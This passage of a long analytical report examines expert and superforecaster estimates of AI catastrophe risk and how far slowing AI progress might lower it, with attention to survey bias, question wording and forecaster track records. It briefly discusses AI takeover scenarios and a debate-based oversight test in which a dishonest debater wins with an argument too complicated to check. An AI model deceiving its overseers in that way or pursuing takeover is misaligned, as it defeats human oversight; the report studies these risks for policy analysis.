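The safety leaders and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed estimated the probability of similar events, but the researchers' question had no deadline. A researcher who, like the 2023 sceptics, expected AI to displace humans in about 2450 could give AI Impacts a high probability and answer almost zero if asked about the same event by 2100.

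## Finding risk estimates that depend on pace

LEAP's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, so her middle band could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percentage points. To narrow that down, we'd need her estimates for two different paces of progress, and very few people have given both. LEAP's experts have answered for both slow and rapid progress, while a few prominent individuals have given one estimate that assumes a certain pace, but none for the other case. Hardly any of these estimates are about a deliberate slowdown.

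### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe if AI reaches a certain level by 2030. LEAP has three such scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The moderate one lies in between. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

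| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No pace stated | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid minus slow | 0.92 points | 4 points | 8 points |

(The last row subtracts one median from another, which needn't equal the difference that the median expert expects.)

The 8-point gap is the largest difference between any two of these figures for 2100, but it isn't necessarily what a slowdown from the present pace would achieve, because the present pace may not lead to the rapid scenario. We can estimate the risk in the moderate scenario from the other figures. When LEAP began in 2025, the average expert reportedly gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, though critics dispute what the wording of that question measured. That leaves 49% for the moderate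 scenario. If the experts still held those views, and their medians behaved like one person's probabilities, the moderate scenario would have this risk by 2100:

(5% − 0.28 × 2% − 0.23 × 10%) / 0.49 = about 4%

On these figures, a shift to the slow scenario would lower the risk by about 2 points if the world is heading for the moderate scenario and by 8 if it is heading for the rapid one. The benefit of slowing down therefore depends heavily on how fast AI would otherwise progress, which experts also disagree about.

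The figures suggest that the experts expect slower progress to do more than postpone the risk. The risk reaches 1% by 2030 in the rapid scenario and by 2050 in the slow one, a lag of 20 years. The lag grows to about 65 years at 2%, which the slow scenario reaches by 2100 and the rapid one would pass in about 2035 if its risk rises steadily between 2030 and 2050. If slower progress only delayed every event by the same number of years, the lag would stay constant and the risk in the slow scenario would eventually catch up.

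One explanation is that the experts think people would use the extra time to make AI safer. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective laws first. The other explanation is that the experts think AI that is still weak in 2030 will stay weak for a long time. In that case, the low risk would have little to do with preparation.

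Experts expect the pace of AI progress to affect everyday harm much less than catastrophic risk. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress, an increase of about half. Experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

### Why a slow future differs from a slowdown

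Suppose a town has more crashes on days when traffic moves slowly, because ice both slows the traffic and causes the crashes. It would be a mistake to conclude that lower speed limits cause crashes. On another road, drivers might go slowly because they are unusually careful, and the low number of crashes would make a speed limit look more useful than it is.

Forecasts about slow AI progress have the same problem. Statisticians distinguish between two quantities:

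P(catastrophe | slow) = the risk if progress turns out to be slow, for whatever reason

P(catastrophe | do(slow)) = the risk if somebody makes progress slow

In LEAP, forecasters are asked for the first, but a government considering a slowdown needs the second. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

An imaginary panellist shows how far apart the two can be. She gives the same answers as LEAP's median expert, 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, and can think of three reasons why progress might be slow.

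| Why progress is slow | Share of slow futures | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is hard to build | 60% | 1% |
| Investors stop paying for it | 20% | 2% |
| Governments hold it back | 20% | 5% |
| All slow futures together | 100% | 2% |

She thinks a deliberate slowdown is the most dangerous of the three because the companies would already know how to build powerful systems and could do so quickly if the agreement failed. In her forecast, the risk is 8 percentage points lower in slow futures than in rapid ones. But if governments slowed AI in a world heading for rapid progress, she would expect the risk to fall from 10% to about 5%, so using the 8-point difference as the benefit of a slowdown would overstate it by about 3 points.

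The 5% estimate applies to cases where governments managed to agree on a slowdown and enforce it. Such governments would probably also be good at preventing AI accidents, so the risk could be higher than 5% if less competent governments imposed the same pace.

A scenario with slow AI progress can easily include other changes that reduce risk. In the "Slow Burn" scenario of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, progress slows, few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms. A forecaster who pictures this world will give a low risk estimate, but partly because of the security measures. The scenario is useful for planning, because a ministry has to prepare for whole situations, but less useful for working out how much the slower pace contributed to the low risk.

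Slower AI progress can also come with serious risks. In *Threat of Sabotage*, a scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries slow AI development by sabotaging and deterring one another. The report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Scher work, judges the risk of catastrophe in that scenario unacceptable. It reaches the same judgment about all its other scenarios except *Off Switch and Halt*, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI activities and then do so. These judgments aren't probabilities, so we can't calculate the difference in risk between scenarios. But they show that people can expect very different risks from two futures that both have slower progress.

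LEAP's figures allow a rough check on whether its experts pictured the slow scenario as a generally safer world. For rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, including 10% from AI, which leaves about 5 points for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. For slow progress, the typical expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other causes. This is only approximate because it combines medians of different quantities, but the experts don't seem to have imagined a more peaceful or cautious world, which should have lowered the other risks too. They may still have imagined a world where AI is harder to build, since that would lower the risk from AI without changing the risk of nuclear war.

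### Forecasts that depend on an arrival date

XPT's superforecasters answered a related question in 2022. They put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but at over 1.5% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence or a similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

Much of this difference may come from the 2100 deadline rather than from the danger of an early arrival. An extinction counts only if it happens by 2100, so AI that arrives in 2060 has 40 years to cause one, while AI that arrives in 2095 has five. A superforecaster could think both equally dangerous in the long run and still give a much higher figure for the early arrival. Asking for the risk within 20 years of arrival would remove this problem, but not the other one, which is that AI may arrive late because it is hard to build.

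Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold could host a pair of questions about the risk of catastrophe with and without a slowdown, but neither is known for one. The answers to such a pair could also make a slowdown look harmful when it would reduce risk. Suppose governments would pause AI only after a frightening accident had shown that the risk was 40%, and the pause would then reduce it to 30%. Without an accident, there would be no pause and the risk would be 5%. An accurate forecaster would answer 30% with a pause and 5% without one, so the pause would appear to add 25 percentage points of risk when it would remove 10.

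McAleese's rule that each year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk avoids this problem because it estimates the effect of extra time. But it is one person's very rough guess.

### People who give one half of a pair

The most alarming estimate that depends on pace comes from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. He wrote on X that human extinction within the next few years looked very likely unless there was regulation or a coordinated slowdown among AI companies. In a reply, he put the risk at 70% over the next three years. The Hindi news report *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, from Aaj Tak, applies the condition to the 70% as well. The Arabic report *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, from Sada El-Balad, gives the 70% without the condition, but adds that Williams thought regulation or an agreement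 to slow down was very possible.

The two readings of Williams's 70% imply different estimates. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would reduce the risk to 10%. If the 70% applies only when neither happens, his overall estimate is 58%. If the 70% is his overall estimate, his estimate for when neither happens must be 85%. The first reading is more likely because his original post included the condition, but we still don't know what risk he would assign to a world that slows down.

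That second figure would be hard to interpret even if he gave it. His condition is that there is neither regulation nor a slowdown, so the alternative includes a world with strict inspections and no change of pace. With a three-year deadline, a catastrophe delayed until the fourth year would also count as avoided.

Paul Christiano has come closer to comparing the risk at two paces. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to run safety at the US government's main AI agency. In a series of public lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to take the fastest route, but he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic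 policy responses.

He therefore starts from a pace faster than the present one, and his condition also covers how carefully people build AI. A company could choose a safer method without taking more years, or take more years and still choose the easiest method. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures, describes the 50% as the risk without significant additional precautions, a condition that doesn't mention pace.

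Christiano gives no number for the other case, and "exceptionally high" could mean many things. All the differences between the fastest route and realistic policy would together account for 10 percentage points of risk if it meant 40%, and 30 points if it meant 20%. He warns that any number is a subjective opinion, since there is no record of similar events to calculate a rate from. By takeover, he means that AI systems would run the world and people would be powerless to stop them, which is different from extinction. He thinks it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die in a takeover.

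According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano leans towards slowing down now, so that companies and governments can build the security and oversight they would need to slow down at the critical moment. If he is right, much of the benefit of an early slowdown comes from making a later one possible. A respondent who considered only the direct effect of the early slowdown would miss that benefit.

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of human extinction at 50% and attaches no condition to that estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now. He lists human actions among the things that affect our chances of survival, so the 50% seems to be an average over what people might do.

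Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance of a long enough pause and a 20% risk of extinction if one happens. For the overall risk to be 50%, the risk without a pause would have to be about 63%, so a pause would lower it by 43 percentage points. If he instead thought the risk with a pause was 45%, the risk without one would be about 52%, and a pause would lower it by only 7 points. Both pairs of estimates fit what he has said. He uses the 50% to show that the most basic disagreements about AI safety remain unresolved, and doesn't claim it is precise.

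Irving has also explained why time might help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he doubts that good behaviour in present AI systems will carry over to superintelligence, because none of the evidence comes from systems that strong. He gives a small example from Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind. The team had trained it to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

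The AI companies mostly deal with this problem by studying the strongest models they can build. Irving describes two alternatives: small experiments designed to reproduce a difficulty that superintelligence would bring, and mathematical models worked out on paper. Neither requires building stronger systems first, so if they work, a slowdown adds useful years of alignment research even while AI capabilities stand still. Someone who thinks we can learn much only from experiments on the strongest models should expect those years to help less.

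Irving's own field also offers a reason for caution. Some researchers hope to supervise superintelligence by having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that the honest one can expose the other's mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI tested this idea with people debating physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but couldn't stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving says there is still no good solution. The problem may need only a few more years of work, or it may be one of the cases where a slowdown can't help.

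He believes AI progress should have slowed down some time ago. He thinks one company would struggle to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. That makes him more hopeful than many people that a slowdown could happen.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a more systematic approach in his October 2025 post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which relates the risk of an AI takeover to how much political will and lead time there is to deal with it. This is closer to the comparison we need, but political will affects more than the time available. A government that cared enough to arrange several extra years would probably also pay for better security and more alignment research. The difference in risk between two of his plans would therefore reflect these measures as well as the delay.

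### Why safeguards are a separate condition

The survey of 272 experts that compared business as usual with pragmatic mitigations is sometimes reported as a single number. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% unless developers introduce more safeguards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports instead that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

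The chance that at least one of the 18 risks causes a catastrophe could be much higher than 10%. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the combined chance would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The true figure depends on how much they overlap, as when the same cyberattack counts as both misuse and a security failure.

A safeguard can reduce risk without changing the pace of AI progress. For example, a company could test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and remove the dangerous knowledge before release, while its models improved just as quickly as before. Progress could also slow without any change in safeguards, if all companies took twice as long to build their next models but carried out no extra tests. Peter Slattery of MIT makes this distinction in passing in a University of Queensland news release (2026),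 where he says that companies and governments have limited incentives to "slow down or invest sufficiently in safety".

A slowdown gives people time to introduce safeguards. If that were the only way it helped, its benefit couldn't exceed the benefit of the safeguards. Suppose better testing would reduce a risk from 15% to 9%. A slowdown that allowed every company to introduce the tests would reduce the risk by 6 percentage points, and one that allowed half of the improvement would reduce it by 3. But if the companies could introduce the same tests next month without slowing down, the extra time wouldn't reduce the risk any further.

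The table shows the condition each estimate depends on. "Chance" means the condition describes how things turn out, and "choice" means it describes something people do.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Estimate for a slower pace | Chance or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 10% if progress is rapid | 2% if progress is slow | Chance |
| XPT's superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Over 1.5% if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | None | Chance |
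| McAleese | Existential catastrophe | 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 | One point lower per year of research | Choice |
| Williams | Extinction within three years | 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | None | Choice, mixed with regulation |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 50% on the fastest and easiest route | "Much lower", with no figure | Choice, mixed with care |
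| Irving | Extinction | About 50% | None | No condition on pace |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | None | Choice, but about safeguards |

Filling the gaps with somebody else's figure confuses the effect of pace with disagreement between forecasters. For example, subtracting LEAP's 2% for slow progress from Williams's 70% gives 68 points, which would mostly measure how much more worried Williams is than the median LEAP expert. He might think that a slowdown would bring the risk down to 5% or only to 60%. Those answers are 55 points apart, more than five times the 10% that LEAP's median expert gave for an AI catastrophe after rapid progress.

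## Checking how far the answers can be trusted

A flaw in a survey can distort one kind of answer and barely affect another. If worried researchers reply more often than their colleagues, the average risk estimate will be too high. But if each respondent estimated the risk at two paces of AI progress, both answers would still be that person's honest view, and only the group's average could be wrong. So it helps to check whether each flaw shifts the risk level, the preferred pace or the difference in risk between paces.

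### Who answered

AI Impacts heard from 15% of the researchers it reached in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. About 35% of the 2023 respondents wanted slower progress, but the share among everyone AI Impacts reached could in principle be anywhere from 5%, if none of the nonrespondents wanted it, to 90%, if all of them did. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end. Critics and defenders of the survey disagree about how much the people who answer differ from those who don't.

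Researchers who spoke to Scientific American think it matters who answers the survey and who doesn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their views heard. She also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

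AI Impacts answered criticisms of this kind in its October 2025 FAQ. Its 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't know that there would be questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm about a subject they had hardly considered.

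This is good evidence that committed safety campaigners did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which depends heavily on the most worried quarter of respondents. If people in that quarter were twice as likely to answer in 2024 as everyone else, correcting for this would lower the mean risk from 18% to between 12% and 16%, depending on how answers are distributed within each quarter.

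AI Impacts' tests don't cover the question about preferred pace, which may be more prone to bias from people declining to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a quick way to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI progress. Anyone who declines for that reason presumably opposes a slowdown, so the survey would miss people who hold that view.

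Two people are far too few to show how common this is, but even a moderate difference in response rates would change the results. If supporters of slower progress were one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share in 2023 would be 26% instead of 35%. If everyone else were one and a half times as likely to answer as they were, it would be 44%. The even split between faster, slower and current speeds could therefore partly reflect who replied.

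Some of the known gaps in who responded may make the survey understate concern. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond gave higher median risks. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacts.

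The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies is harder to correct for. In 2023, the median estimate was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents, but "industry" includes many firms that build nothing near the frontier. Staff at the leading companies know most about the present pace, so their absence may affect estimates of how pace changes the risk more than estimates of the risk itself.

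### An audience that chose to come

A self-selected group can give very different answers from AI researchers. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 attendees who filled in a questionnaire both before and after. Before the talk, their median answer for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was about 50%. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16% to the question this one was based on.

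Self-selection probably explains much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it. Kestin and Soares had people choose from ranges instead of writing in a number, and they asked two and a half years later. They also told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". A pace-conditional pair would also have asked about the risk if governments did intervene. Without that second question, the answers can't show how much the audience thought intervention would help.

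After the event, which lasted about an hour, the median estimate was in the 60–80% range, up from before, and the mean had risen by 6 percentage points. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

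The higher estimates don't show that the audience came to think a slowdown would help more. Listeners whom Soares convinced that alignment is very hard may also have decided that a few extra years wouldn't be enough.

### The wording of the questions

In 2023, Karger and colleagues tested how much the form of a question could change people's estimates of human extinction by 2100. When members of the public answered in percentages, their median was 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) treats this result as proof that how a question is presented can bias answers enormously.

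AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant one in a million when they wrote 5%. Someone who had such a tiny number in mind but felt obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant a probability near zero. Those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest, whereas one might expect them to give lower ones if their first guess had been thousands of times too high. These are good reasons to think the 5% isn't a slip, but they don't show that it is right, or that researchers would keep to it after seeing the odds of a lightning strike.

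The same effect would also change any difference in percentage points. Suppose someone says that a slowdown would reduce the risk from 5% to 3%. If the other format shrank both answers by a factor of 750,000, they would become 1 in 15 million and 1 in 25 million. She'd still think the slowdown removed 40% of the risk, but the reduction would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1 in 37.5 million. The ratio between the risks at two paces of progress can therefore stay the same even when a framing effect makes the risk level and the difference meaningless.

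Earlier estimates can influence answers too. XPT's organisers gave participants a list of seven previous forecasts of AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. The list may have influenced the experts' 3% estimate for extinction, but the superforecasters were given the same list and estimated 0.38%.

Dietterich's narrower complaint about wording is that some of AI Impacts' questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. If someone thinks there is only a 50% chance that it ever will, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, they put the overall risk from such machines at 2.5%. The direct questions about extinction don't include the assumption, so the wording affects the risk level only where people quote the conditional answer as if it were unconditional.

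#### Two dates for nearly the same event

The wording problem that matters most for a slowdown may be in questions that don't mention catastrophe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close.

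Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about occupations and tasks differ. The question about occupations followed several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

Another change in format moved the date for tasks. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year gave answers that implied a 50% date 34 years away.

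These dates affect the band because they determine how long people have to prepare. Suppose again that preparation could take anywhere from one year to 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that it must be complete by the forecast date. The chance that a two-year slowdown makes the difference is then:

| Version of the question in 2023 | Years until the 50% date | Band for a two-year slowdown |
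|---|---|---|
| All tasks, naming a year | 17 | 1.6 points |
| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 | 1.2 points |
| All tasks, naming a probability | 34 | 0.8 points |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 | 0.3 points |

The largest band is about five times the smallest, even though no respondent has changed their mind about alignment. Anyone who calculates a band from forecast dates is relying on dates that can shift by 69 years when a single word changes.

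#### Shares of a panel reported as probabilities

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It would be hard to pay people for predicting the right scenario, because real progress won't match any description exactly. So the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. It then reported these percentages as probabilities, including the 23% chance of rapid progress and the 28% chance of slow progress.

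Bouchard objected that a predicted share is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well be nearly certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The predicted share would match the probability only if everyone on the panel were bound to choose the same scenario in 2030 and each forecaster reported the average share she expected.

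Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the method as a way to reward accurate answers, but agreed that the results needed to be described more clearly. By 2 December 2025, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited another critic, who writes as titotal, with helping to persuade the institute to make the change.

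The correction doesn't affect LEAP's estimates of 2% risk after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, because those answers assume a scenario and don't depend on how likely it is. But it undermines the calculation that put the risk in the moderate scenario at about 4%, because that calculation treated the shares as probabilities. If the typical expert gives slow progress a 15% chance and rapid progress a 35% chance, the risk in the moderate scenario is 2.4%. If those chances are 50% and 10%, it is 7.5%. Moving from moderate to slow progress would then reduce the risk by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 under the original shares.

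Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario wasn't slow. By 2030 in that scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and the panel had no option for near-stagnation. Murphy replied that panellists could choose the nearest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025. If the 2026 survey kept these descriptions, someone who shares that view would be estimating the risk under something close to a five-year halt, while Bouchard would be estimating the risk under considerable progress. This problem affects the difference directly, because "slow" would cover very different changes of pace.

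An expert's forecast can also change when others report it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says the same in the body of the article, but the summary above it says "this decade", which would move the end of the forecast period from 2036 to about 2030.

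### Track records

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of XPT's questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These results therefore give no reason to trust one group's estimate of extinction risk more than the other's, though the experts' is about eight times as high.

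Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
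| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts were less surprised each time. But the three results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

A later group did better on tests of this kind. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so they were more worried than most AI researchers.

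| Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

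They predicted AI's effects outside the tests less accurately. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that their forecasts would probably have been far too low even with a current one. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

These forecasters expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as actually did. That error bears on half of the case for slowing down, because people who expect institutions to keep up with AI usually expect voters to push them. One question about one country can't settle how quickly societies respond, but hardly any other forecasts on that subject can be checked against a known answer.

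#### From capabilities to the effect of delay

If forecasters underestimate AI progress, dangerous systems may arrive sooner than they expect. In the earlier example, preparation takes between 1.6 and 16 years and advanced AI is ten years away, so the risk is 20% and a two-year slowdown has a band of 8 points. If advanced AI is really six years away, the risk rises to 43% and the band to about 12 points. But if preparation needs at least nine years, a two-year slowdown doesn't leave enough time, and the band falls to zero. Correcting the capabilities forecast clearly raises the risk, but it can increase or decrease the difference between paces. It may also change which pace people prefer, since someone who wanted "current speed" might not want it after learning how fast that is.

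Forecasters' track records can't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AI test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores bring human-level AI closer.

Nobody has a track record of predicting how slower AI progress would affect catastrophic risk. Forecasters may correctly predict when AI advances will happen without knowing what a delay would do, just as a teacher may correctly predict the date of every exam without knowing how much a student would learn in two extra weeks. The teacher could compare students who got the extra time with those who didn't, but we can't compare a world that slowed AI progress with one that didn't. If a slowdown never happens, nobody can check the forecasts that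 assumed it.

Even if AI progress did slow, we would learn little about which forecasters had judged the effect well. Suppose one forecaster expected a slowdown to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 14%, and another expected the risk to stay at 20%. If governments slow AI and no catastrophe follows, the first had given that outcome an 86% chance and the second 80%. The result favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.075, which is almost no evidence.

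Forecasters might get better practice from predicting smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict harms ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. The smaller harms happen often enough to observe, so comparing them with the forecasts could show whether a forecaster's risk estimates are too high or too low. To test their judgments about pace, forecasters would also have to predict how the smaller harms change when AI progress speeds up or slows down.

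Little evidence shows that people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over decades. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on long-range forecasters, and an analysis that found Metaculus predictions were less accurate for more distant events. This is a reason to widen the range around every estimate for 2100, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

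### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by machines that don't exist yet by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, or by calculating it, as an astronomer does for an asteroid's orbit. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford reports, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

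In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden and some people bear more of it than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but a slowdown would impose a far heavier burden. The essay appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in July 2024, and they still list it among their foundational essays in *The newsletter at a glance*.

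They are right that a forecaster's credentials can't replace reasons here, since neither superforecasters nor AI researchers have seen alignment succeed or fail on a superintelligence. But a government that lets AI continue at its present pace is also acting on a belief that reasonable people reject, either that the danger is small or that a slowdown wouldn't reduce it. AI Impacts makes a similar point in its FAQ. Every policy relies on guesses about the future, and it is often better to use the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

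The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that policymakers can class some risks as too speculative and set them aside. That objection seems fair, since a risk without a reliable estimate isn't necessarily small, but it doesn't make the existing estimates more reliable.

The discussion of the essay on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former name, includes an objection that applies directly to comparisons between slower and faster AI progress. The objection is that forecasters seem to imagine AI capabilities growing while safety does not improve, which would be hopelessly unrealistic because companies make their systems more controllable and reliable as a normal part of developing products. Climate forecasting is easier because forecasters can separate business as usual fairly cleanly from efforts to reduce the harm.

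If forecasters do imagine this, they will overestimate both the risk and how much a slowdown would reduce it. Suppose a forecaster would, on reflection, put the risk at 20% at the present pace and 14% with a slowdown. If she forgets the safety work that companies would do anyway, she might put the risk at the present pace at 35%. If she then remembers that work when she pictures the slowdown, she will report a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 6.

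An interviewer could reduce this problem by telling respondents to take into account the safety work that companies would do for commercial reasons. Respondents would still disagree about how much that work would reduce the risk. Irving, for example, doubts that good behaviour in today's products will carry over to superintelligence, so he would probably expect ordinary product development to remove little of the danger.

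None of this directly affects a preference for slower progress, because a preference doesn't include a probability. But anyone who prefers a slowdown because of catastrophic risk has made the same uncertain judgment about how likely a catastrophe is, without writing it down.

One response is to rely on rough numbers only where rough numbers are enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. That argument is persuasive for measures that take few resources and add no danger. But a slowdown could remove at most one percentage point of risk, and it could also add some. If two extra years halved a 1% risk, but a less careful rival took the lead and added a percentage point, the slowdown would raise the risk from 1% to 1.5%.

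## Calculating a range and asking a better question

Calculating a range for a slowdown's effect on catastrophic risk requires three numbers: the present risk, the share of that risk the slowdown would remove, and h, the risk it would add. Surveys provide several groups' estimates of the present risk. Hardly anyone has estimated the other two, so most of the results here show what would follow if a group held certain beliefs about them, rather than what the group actually believes.

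The slowdown in these calculations covers all AI projects alike, starts soon and makes each new level of capability arrive two years later.

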